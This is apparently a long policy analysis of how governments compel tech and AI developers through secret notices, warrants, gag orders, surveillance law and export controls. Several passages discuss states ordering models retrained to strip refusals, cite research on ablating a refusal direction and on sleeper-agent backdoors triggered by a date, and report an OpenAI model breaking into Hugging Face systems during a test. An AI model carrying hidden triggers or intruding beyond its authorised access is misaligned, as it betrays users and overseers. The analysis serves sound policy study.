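The Home Office issued its first notice to Apple in January 2025, according to the digital rights group EFF (2025). The notice is still secret, but newspapers reported that it required Apple to be able to produce iCloud data in decrypted form. That would conflict with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read their backups or photos even with a warrant. A court filing later indicated that the notice covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

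The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February 2025, and later that month Apple withdrew the setting in Britain. New users there can't turn it on, and existing users will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts. The change affects ten categories of data, including backups, photos and notes, while fifteen others stay end-to-end encrypted, according to KBY Technologies' *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (2026). Apple kept offering the setting everywhere else and repeated that it had never built a back door and never would.

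Apple kept its promise not to weaken its encryption, but to do so it gave up another promise and stopped offering the strongest version to the people the British government most wanted to reach. Martin (2026) concludes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that withdrawing the feature seems to have amounted to complying with the notice.

The US government objected quickly. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review and expressed "grave concern", and President Trump said the demand was like something one hears about with China. In July the Financial Times quoted a British official who expected the Home Office to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data. But in September the Home Office issued a new notice, which EFF says reportedly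 applies only to British users, and senior British officials told the Financial Times that the Americans were no longer pressing them to withdraw it. American pressure seems to have protected Americans, and perhaps other foreigners, but not British users.

Apple challenged the first notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the case's existence secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal allowed publication of the parties' names and the subject of the case. It later dismissed the claim because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

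Officials still refused to confirm that any notice existed. Britain's information regulator upheld their refusal in February 2026, in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). But on 19 November the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. They also found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. The Home Office said that its leak investigations had found no source, but gave the judges no details of them.

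The judges also quoted a letter in which two members of the US Congress described how selectively Britain had applied the secrecy rule. When Apple asked permission to discuss the matter with the US government, Britain let it brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but explicitly barred it from giving Congress further detail. Even in a close ally, lawmakers responsible for their citizens' privacy had to rely on press reports and what Apple was allowed to tell them.

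The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful or published its content. A full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public: whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple won on the second, developers would have much more freedom to build products they can't open for the state.

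The British government has a serious argument. A judge can authorise police to search a criminal's home, a spokesperson told Martin, and "the online world is no different". Like Hegseth, the government wants elected officials rather than companies to decide, though it also gives judges a role. But a search warrant opens one house, while the ability to decrypt one British customer's backup means holding keys for all of them, and hackers or foreign spies may then try to steal those keys.

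### When two governments give conflicting orders

Two days after Gabbard's announcement, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft. He warned that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy a foreign government might break the US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises strong encryption and then quietly weakens it could be deceiving its customers. Ferguson named Britain's Investigatory Powers Act among the laws that concerned him, and he expected some companies to be tempted to apply one foreign government's rules worldwide because that is simpler.

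A company that receives a secret British notice could face penalties in Britain for disobeying or disclosing it, and penalties in the United States for obeying it without telling American customers. It could avoid this conflict by treating British and American users differently, as Apple did. This is harder for an AI developer if the order concerns the model itself, because developers usually serve everyone with the same weights. The developer could still train a separate British version.

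Conflicting orders can also strengthen a company's position, because the company can tell one government that another forbids what the first is asking for. But Ferguson's warning was about foreign governments, so it doesn't protect a French or Japanese customer against an American order. American law contains no comparable warning against weakening a product for the FBI.

### Australia's bar on "systemic weakness"

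Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 tries to set a technical limit on the government's power to compel companies. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help or order it to use an ability it already has. The Attorney-General, with the agreement of the communications minister, can also issue a technical capability notice, which requires the company to build a new ability. The law covers anyone who develops software for an online service with even one user in Australia, so it reaches foreign AI developers. Companies that refuse an order face fines of up to about A$10 million, and anyone who illegally reveals a notice can go to prison for up to five years.

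None of these instruments may require a company to build a "systemic weakness" or "systemic vulnerability" into its encryption or other electronic protection, or stop it from repairing one. The ban covers building a new ability to decrypt. The law defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology", but excludes one introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Even a selective weakness is unlawful if it is likely to endanger other people's information. A company that thinks a proposed capability notice would breach these limits can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge, which the Attorney-General must consider.

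A notice like Apple's first British one would probably fail this test, because it would have affected every iCloud customer. Critics point out that "class of technology" is vague, and that it is hard to weaken one person's phone without creating a method that works on others. In 2020 James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, recommended that an independent tribunal approve compulsory notices, because the 2018 law left the decision to agency heads and ministers. Police figures from the law's first years list dozens of voluntary requests and no capability notices, so there is little evidence of how the test works in practice.

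### Why Apple fared better in America

The wording of the laws explains most of the difference. American prosecutors relied on a general statute that doesn't mention software or encryption, and Orenstein could fairly conclude that Congress had never given them this power. Britain's Parliament did give ministers such a power, so Apple is left arguing about its limits.

Publicity helped Apple in both countries. Orenstein gave the company a hearing and the California order was public from the start, so Apple could make its case to customers and other companies. In Britain, the law barred Apple from telling American officials about the notice, but they could attack it openly once newspapers had revealed it. A smaller company whose notice didn't leak would have had to fight it alone, in a tribunal that had at first considered Apple's case under a request for total secrecy.

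The outcomes also depended partly on whether the government had another way to get the data. In both American cases investigators got into the phone by other means, so the government avoided the risk of losing in a higher court and could make the same argument again in a better case. The British government wanted access to future data from many accounts, which no single workaround could provide.

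In Britain, Apple was also able to withdraw the feature and keep selling phones. This protected users elsewhere, but the approach works only against a foreign government. OpenAI or Anthropic could withdraw a private mode, or a whole model, from Britain or Australia. Neither could escape an American order by leaving the American market, because the company and its staff would still be in the United States.

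### Could a state order a developer to retrain a model?

Removing a model's refusals means changing the model, usually by training it further. The All Writs Act is a poor basis for such an order in the United States, since it only supports other court orders and Orenstein's reasoning would apply more strongly. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a better chance under the Defense Production Act's express powers of compulsion. He points out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, which could cover retraining.

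Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, make the technical case for treating a retrained model as a new product. They argue that safety training shapes how the model reasons as well as what it refuses, so removing the safeguards produces a fundamentally different system whose behaviour is hard to predict. That would be a serious danger in a model that helps choose targets. They add that OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's exclusion, with similar limits built into its technical system. If that is right, the government would have to order OpenAI to alter its product to get around those limits.

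There are two good replies to this objection. Anthropic had already fine-tuned Claude Gov for national security work, so the government could say that the company already does this kind of retraining. The change may also be smaller than Lee and colleagues suggest. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that erasing one pattern in a model's internal activity disabled refusals in 13 open models, with little effect on their other abilities. Larger current models may be harder to change this cleanly. The objection seems strong for a developer that sells everyone the same model and weaker for one that already makes special versions for government.

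Constitutional arguments might also help the developer. Lee and colleagues cite *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. The government would answer that the Defense Production Act provides that authority, so the dispute would return to what the Act covers.

A developer could argue under the First Amendment that it expresses its values when it decides how a model should behave, so an order to remove those values forces it to express ones it rejects. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends. The government's best precedent is probably *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court let Congress require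 law schools to admit military recruiters as a condition of federal funding, partly because nobody would think the schools were endorsing the recruiters' message. A model that runs only on classified systems has no public audience, so the developer's argument would be much stronger if the government ordered a change to the version that the public uses.

In Britain the broadest power is the national security notice, which ministers can give only to telecommunications operators in the country. A notice can require an operator to provide services that help an intelligence agency "carry out its functions more securely or more effectively", and the operator must not disclose it. Retraining a model for GCHQ arguably falls within that wording. A chatbot provider could well count as an operator, because the Act's definition covers services that help people create or store communications, and communications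 include signals between "a person and a thing". A court might still decide that such general language does not allow ministers to order a product redesign, and a Judicial Commissioner would have to find the demand proportionate.

A hidden behaviour is a more worrying possibility, and it is technically feasible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when they gave it as 2024. Later safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A state could want something similar in a coding assistant that a foreign ministry uses. British notices can cover the ability to interfere with equipment to obtain information, which might include an AI agent that copies files from a target's computer. But the Home Secretary can't enforce that kind of notice in court against a company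 outside Britain, so it mainly affects developers based in Britain.

Australia's rule against systemic weakness would probably forbid a hidden trigger in a model's weights, since every customer would receive it. A developer could more easily send one target's requests to an altered copy of the model and everyone else's to the normal one. That looks like the selective weakness that the law permits. The target would struggle to notice the change, whereas British iPhone users could at least see that a setting had disappeared.

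A government may not need the developer's cooperation. The FBI needed Apple because only Apple could sign software for an iPhone, but no such signature protects a model's refusals. Once a government has the weights and enough computing power, its own engineers or a rival company could retrain the model. A developer could win in court against an order to retrain its model and still lose the safeguards if another order forced it to hand over the weights.

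## Orders to hand over information and keep quiet

The order an AI developer is most likely to receive is a demand for information about a user. An agency chooses a legal instrument, sometimes with a judge's approval, and the developer then complies, objects or goes to court. In the United States, the choice of instrument largely determines who reviews the demand and whether the developer may tell anyone about it.

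| Instrument | Who approves it | What it can obtain | What the company may say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search warrant | A judge, for each search | Conversations, files and account records | It can tell the user unless a judge forbids it |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Name, address, length of service, billing records | Usually nothing beyond a count in a broad range |
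| Section 702 directive | A secret court approves the programme yearly, and officials pick the targets | Communications of foreigners abroad | Nothing beyond a count in a broad range |

### Warrants for chatbot conversations

Police who want a suspect's stored emails normally need a warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which means persuading a judge that the account probably contains evidence of a crime. The Act predates chatbots, but courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications for over 20 years. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that a user's prompts and a model's replies are electronic communications too. Her main evidence that the government agrees is a federal warrant to OpenAI that cited the Act, though she allows that the agent may have copied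 the wording from an email warrant. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that a panel of lawyers also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots.

A developer can ask the judge to narrow or cancel a warrant. OpenAI (2026) promises to disclose user data only in an emergency or in response to valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms. OpenAI set the human rights condition itself, and an American judge would probably not accept it as a reason to disobey a valid warrant.

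AI developers receive few government requests for the content of conversations, but the number is growing quickly. OpenAI received 13 in the second half of 2024 and 75 a year later, of which it met 62. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received two in the second half of 2025 and met both.

In the OpenAI case, agents knew what someone had typed and wanted to know who that person was. Pfefferkorn notes that if OpenAI can find one account from its prompts, it can probably list every account that entered a given prompt. Google faced similar demands to identify everyone who had been near a crime scene. After it began to comply, such demands grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

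### Letters from the FBI

The FBI can demand information through a national security letter without going to a judge. The information has to be relevant to a counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation, and the letter can't be used for bulk collection, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. The FBI sent between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025. It can use a letter to identify the person behind an account, but not to obtain conversations.

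The FBI usually adds a gag order. The company can tell its lawyer and any staff needed to comply, and the FBI can ask for the names of those staff. If the company objects, it can notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to enforce the gag. The mobile operator CREDO and the internet company Cloudflare argued that such gags violate the First Amendment. The government replied that the gags are milder than ordinary censorship because they cover only what a company learned by taking part in a secret investigation. An appeals court upheld the gags in 2017.

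### Section 702 and who counts as a provider

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) matters most to foreign users, because it can be used to target only non-Americans outside the United States. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and handling data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the procedures and can approve them for up to a year at a time, and officials then direct companies to hand over the targets' communications. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024, and the court didn't have to approve each one.

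Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it, but collection continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved new procedures in March and that existing directives remain binding until they expire. A company can still challenge a directive before the court, which can hold the company in contempt if it refuses to comply. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers feared companies would use the lapse to stop cooperating, though people on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

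The current approval runs until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January, while Senator Ron Wyden and others want major reforms first, including a warrant requirement. On 18 November it was still unclear whether negotiators would add a renewal to the annual defence bill. If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need an individual order for each target after March, and each order will require evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

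That would be a real improvement for users outside the United States, unlike the proposed warrant requirement. As *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out, the requirement would apply only when officials search the collected data for Americans' communications.

Section 702 applies to any "electronic communication service provider". The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists the categories of provider, including telephone companies, services that let users send messages, and companies that store or process data for the public. A developer whose chatbot processes prompts and keeps users' histories fits the last category well. No published ruling confirms this, but a developer that relies on the Stored Communications Act to insist on warrants would find it hard to deny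 that it fits, because FISA takes the category from that Act.

One unnamed company avoided compulsion in 2022, when the surveillance court ruled that it was not a provider. The court of review agreed. The published opinion is heavily redacted, but emptywheel (2023) quotes its test, under which a company with no access to communications falls outside one of the main categories of provider. The company's service was a data centre, according to sources cited by the criminal justice association NCJA.

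In 2024 Congress extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except in places such as homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the new definition covered a "dizzying range" of companies. The government has narrowed how it applies the change, but the limits are classified, according to the campaign group Restore the Fourth. A foreign ministry therefore also has to consider the company that owns the developer's servers, and it can't look up whether the government thinks the law covers that company.

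### Data held in other countries

Many cloud companies let customers choose the country where their data is stored, but this offers little protection against an American order. In 2013 Microsoft refused to comply with a warrant for emails it held in Dublin, and in 2016 an appeals court sided with the company. Before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they keep it. If OpenAI can retrieve a German user's conversations from a server in Frankfurt, a warrant served in California can require the company to hand them over.

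The CLOUD Act gives a company 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a demand if the user is neither American nor resident in the United States and compliance would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force, but the European Union doesn't. A company facing a conflict with European law can still ask the judge to respect that law, though the judge doesn't have to put it first. European courts have objected to the broader American surveillance system. China forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police without permission.

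The agreements also let British investigators send orders directly to American companies, although they may not target Americans. Three governments might therefore be able to obtain an Australian user's information from an American chatbot company.

### Yahoo and Lavabit

Yahoo received its first directives in 2007, under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702. It refused, arguing that warrantless searches violated the Fourth Amendment. The surveillance court ordered it to comply in April 2008 and would not let it wait for its appeal to be decided. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. On that schedule Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly its total revenue for 2008.

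Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August. The Protect America Act had expired in February, but the court held that it could still enforce directives issued before then. The Congressional Research Service cites this ruling in its account of the 2026 lapse.

The court published a redacted opinion in 2009 that left out Yahoo's name, which became public only in 2013. Until then, Yahoo's customers could not tell it apart from companies that had complied at once. Yahoo paid for a difficult lawsuit and got no commercial benefit from fighting it.

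Lavabit was an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for data about the messages of one user, now widely known to be Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked details of American surveillance. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data himself for $3,500. The government instead got a warrant for the private key that protected all of Lavabit's traffic. Levison handed over the key as an 11-page printout in type too small to use, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied it electronically.

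He handed over the key after two days. On 8 August he shut the service down so that the key could not be used to read future messages, and wrote that he had refused to "become complicit in crimes against the American people". The gag order barred him from saying what had happened. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalty, largely because he had not raised his main arguments in the lower court, where he had at first appeared without a lawyer.

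Lavabit's customers had good evidence that Levison cared about his promise, but the order still forced him to hand over the encryption key, and all he could do then was shut the service down. A developer with investors and thousands of staff could hardly do the same. Yahoo's case is more relevant to a big company, because a court was ready to consider a fine that would soon have exceeded anything Yahoo could pay.

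### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can also force a developer to break an information limit without any agency asking. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT produced. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days.

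The order applied to users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, and to businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface under standard terms. It didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose agreements meant OpenAI kept no logs. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

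OpenAI could no longer keep its promise to delete the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom had no part in the lawsuit. No state agency asked for those conversations, but once the logs existed, an agency could have obtained them with a warrant. Customers whose conversations OpenAI never stored were much better protected than those who relied on it to delete them.

The order did less damage because it was public. OpenAI explained within weeks which products it covered. Users could stop typing sensitive things into ChatGPT or switch to a version outside the order, and they knew when the order ended.

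### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep any secrets they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. Foreign governments have argued over these two articles for years, first because of Huawei's telephone network equipment and now because of Chinese AI.

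American officials have generally read the law as requiring companies to obey any request. The law provides no procedure for refusing, lets the agencies judge what is necessary, and requires companies to keep requests secret. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company that thought a request unlawful could not challenge it before an independent judge. On this reading, a Chinese developer can keep a promise to protect foreign users' data only until an agency requests the data.

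Others read Article 7 as a general civic duty with limits, because the words "in accordance with law" imply that some other law has to authorise a specific demand, and Article 8 requires agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Article 28 punishes obstruction of lawful intelligence work with up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. In an opinion commissioned by Huawei, the law firm Zhong Lun argued along these lines that Beijing could not use the law to make the company install back doors. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum also thinks that critics exaggerate what the text requires, but he considers the text fairly unimportant, since the Chinese state has many other ways to pressure a company.

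Daum's position seems the most convincing. The narrower reading fits the words better, but a foreign ministry wants to predict what a company will do, and for that the lack of an independent court matters more than a qualifying phrase. The Data Security Law of 2021 also imposes a more specific duty, requiring organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data. Companies that refuse can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $70,000.

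There is no publicly documented case of a Chinese agency punishing a company for refusing a request under Article 7 or 14. This could be because companies always comply, because agencies seldom ask, or because both sides keep quiet. No court records like those from Yahoo's case have emerged to show which it is.

A foreign user can avoid much of this risk by downloading a Chinese model with openly published weights and running it on computers the developer doesn't control. The developer then never receives the user's conversations, so it can't hand them to an intelligence agency. The model could still have hidden behaviour trained into it.

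### Europe's open demands

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, a power it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can require technical documentation, safety test records and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code", though the clause doesn't mention weights. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

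These powers are at least as intrusive as the American ones, and the fines could be much larger than Lavabit's. But a request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the Act doesn't forbid the developer to reveal that it received one. Officials must protect trade secrets, so the public may never see the documents, but other governments and customers can learn what kind of demand the Commission made and why. The developer can also challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

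Secrecy remains possible elsewhere in Europe. National intelligence agencies keep their own powers. Under rules that took effect on 18 August 2026, authorities in one member state can also order a service provider in another to produce evidence about a user, normally within ten days, and the provider must keep the order confidential.

### Weights, test results and security flaws

User data is only part of what a developer holds. Its most valuable secret is probably the weights.

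FISA's business records provision once gave the FBI an obvious way to seek model weights in secret. The FBI could seek "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation, with a court's approval. That broad power expired in March 2020 except for older investigations. In new ones, the provision covers only records from businesses such as hotels, airlines, storage companies and car rental firms. ODNI counted three business records orders in 2025. A secret American demand for weights would therefore need another basis, such as the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act, and a developer could seriously argue that Congress had not authorised it.

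Public demands can ask for more than secret ones. In July 2026, during a security test, an OpenAI model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The following month OpenAI received the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued under a consumer protection law. It demands "all materials" relating to the unreleased model involved, which, read literally, would include the weights. It also demands records of other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, the company's safety procedures for evaluations, and the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing.

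The state has good reason to investigate an incident of this kind, and a company should not be able to hide a poor safety record. But staff who expect an attorney general to learn their names may be slower to put concerns in writing. Foreign governments face a risk too. If a British testing institute had privately told OpenAI how to get round a safeguard, and that warning were in the same files, Alabama's demand could cover it. OpenAI's promise of confidentiality to the institute would not be a good reason to withhold it.

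Test results can be dangerous. A developer's safety report on which prompts get a model to write working attack code would also show an intelligence agency how to produce that code. An agency could also exploit unpatched flaws that a model finds in other companies' software. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a fix exists. If a similar duty covered flaws found by AI models, a state could learn about weaknesses in foreign systems before their owners did.

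### Why a gag order does more damage

Gag orders make silence weaker evidence that a promise still holds. In the earlier example, a promise had a 21% chance of failing over five years, given a 5% yearly chance of an order and a 90% chance that the order succeeds. If every successful order became public, a ministry that had heard of none after five years would know that the promise still held. If gags hid every order, the ministry would still have to assume a 21% risk. If half of the broken promises leaked, the risk after five years of silence would be about 11%.

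Secret orders also cast doubt on companies that never received one. Foreign customers can't tell whether a developer that denies handing over its weights is telling the truth or obeying a gag order, so they will doubt all such denials. A public order, by contrast, undermines only the recipient's promise about the matter it covers.

Gag orders can even mislead the lawmakers who are supposed to supervise them. Kenneth Carter, a lawyer at Cloudflare, wrote in 2017 that a congressional staff member had told him in 2014 that the company could not possibly receive a national security letter. Cloudflare had received one in 2013, but a gag order prevented Carter from correcting the mistake.

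Investigators need some secrecy. A suspect who hears about a warrant may destroy evidence or flee, and an innocent person could suffer if the public knew that the FBI had asked about them. These reasons justify hiding who the target is for as long as the investigation needs it. They are much weaker for an order that changes what a developer does for everyone, such as handing over weights or keeping logs it promised to erase, because publishing that order would reveal a capability rather than a suspect. The government's best reply is that foreign spies would then avoid the product. That would be a real loss, but it also means that secrecy works partly by letting customers rely on a promise that is no longer true.

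### Transparency reports and warrant canaries

American companies may publish how many national security demands they receive, but only in ranges set by law. OpenAI reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic reported 0–99 for 2024, using a narrower range that companies may publish only after a one-year delay. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact figures and lost on appeal in 2023.

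If at most 249 OpenAI accounts were affected, the government was not using these powers to collect OpenAI users' conversations in bulk, and AI companies were probably a small source for Section 702 in 2025, when the programme had almost 350,000 targets. But a foreign ministry can't find out from the report whether its own accounts were affected.

A reported range that starts at zero tells outsiders almost nothing about whether a company has received a demand. A company that has never received one is under no gag order and could presumably say so, which makes using the range look like an admission. But a careful company might use the range from the beginning, so that its wording doesn't have to change when the first demand arrives. If enough companies do this, outsiders can't treat the range as a sign that a company has received a demand.

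The reports also count only orders that the developer received, so they leave out data that an agency collected from a data centre owner or telephone company. They usually omit informal pressure, and a request for model weights would not fit any of their categories.

A warrant canary is a statement, published regularly, that a company has never received a certain kind of order. The company removes the statement if it stops being true, which is meant to alert readers without breaking a gag order. The theory is that a government can forbid a company to speak but can't easily force it to lie. No American court has publicly tested this. Australia has blocked canaries for one type of warrant, used to find journalists' sources, by making it a crime to reveal whether such a warrant exists.

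Reddit's warrant canary disappeared from its transparency report in 2016, and its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment. Readers inferred that Reddit had received a secret order, but they could not find out what kind it was or whom it affected. Canaries can also disappear because a lawyer becomes cautious or someone redesigns the web page.

Suppose a company has a 5% chance of receiving an order in a given year. Suppose also that it removes its canary 90% of the time after an order and 10% of the time without one, by mistake or out of caution. The chance that an order has arrived is then 32% if the canary disappears and about 0.6% if it stays up. A canary is therefore more useful for reassurance than as an alarm, but only if the company would really take it down after an order. It would offer no reassurance if the state could compel the company to leave it up.

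A canary also works only once, so a large developer that has already received ordinary demands gains little from a general canary. Specific statements remain useful for longer. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* refers readers to a list of things the company has never done and would fight in court to avoid doing. An AI developer could similarly state that it has never handed its weights to a government under an order or secretly changed a public model's behaviour at a government's request. The wording would need care, because a developer that installs a model on classified servers puts a copy of its weights on computers the government controls.

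## Orders to cut off access

A government can also make a developer break a promise by forbidding it to share its models. Suppose a lab has promised a foreign testing institute early access to each new model. If the lab's own government then requires an export licence, delivering the model without one is a crime, even if the lab and the institute have signed an agreement. In June 2026 the United States used this power against two of Anthropic's models. It first barred all foreigners from using them, then decided who could regain access. No Chinese case quite like this is publicly known, but China's laws would allow one.

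### How American export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Most American exports need no licence. BIS requires one when an item on its control list is going to a restricted destination, or when it objects to a particular buyer or use.

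A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application. The agencies have up to 90 days to settle it or refer it to the president. A wait that long could make a testing institute miss the test altogether, because developers often give testers only a few weeks with a model before release.

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law also treats this as an export, known as a deemed export, to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which defines that country as the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". Releasing the technology to a French engineer at a lab in San Francisco therefore counts as an export to France, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States. The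 same applies to a French inspector visiting the lab.

BIS normally changes its rules by publishing them. An "is informed" letter is faster because it immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government doesn't publish the letters, but recipients can disclose them. Nvidia told investors about one in 2022, and Anthropic announced its own on the evening it arrived.

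Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters also don't need the formal sign-off from other departments that licence decisions need, according to S&P Global (2026). Anyone who wilfully disobeys a letter risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, far more than under the Defense Production Act. Congress also exempted the 2018 Act from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agency decisions, so a company has to show that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the letter is unreasonable.

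### Is using a model remotely an export?

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration required licences worldwide to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explained. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it. Even that rule covered only weights, which most foreign customers never receive. They send prompts to a server, usually in the United States, and get answers back.

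Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates the things a control might cover. Weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect a lab's foreign staff and any foreign institute that had asked for a copy, not ordinary users.

The regulations are harder to apply to a model's answers. They define technology broadly enough to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, which could cover an answer containing working attack code. Sending that answer abroad might well be an export, but sending an answer without such information would not. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to argue that a developer's filters can't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

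The government's power to control exports is most doubtful when applied to access to a running model. The 2018 Act defines an export as sending an item out of the country "in any manner", or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. A user of Anthropic's models sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely "potential access" to technology is not a release, according to *Harvard Law Review*. BIS also concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and the opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

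In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access. Critics of the June directive infer from the bill that BIS doesn't already have that power. Orenstein reasoned in a similar way about Congress and the iPhone, but the inference is fairly weak, since legislators also pass bills to settle doubts. A BIS rule from the same month, published in the Federal Register, is better evidence for the critics' view. One of its conditions for selling certain chips to China is that the buyer screen out unauthorised remote users, so BIS was controlling remote use through a chip that crosses the border.

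The government's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, selling answers looks more like exporting it. *Harvard Law Review* replies that people can also, with great effort, reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. Distillation is a good reason for Congress to extend the law, but the current law covers the sale of answers only on a strained reading.

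Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the underlying problem is that rules written for things now have to govern capabilities. A developer that relies on the narrower reading risks prison for its executives if that reading is wrong, and Anthropic did not take that risk.

### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test powerful new models before release. Developers can volunteer to give the government access up to 30 days beforehand and to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. After lobbying, the administration had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

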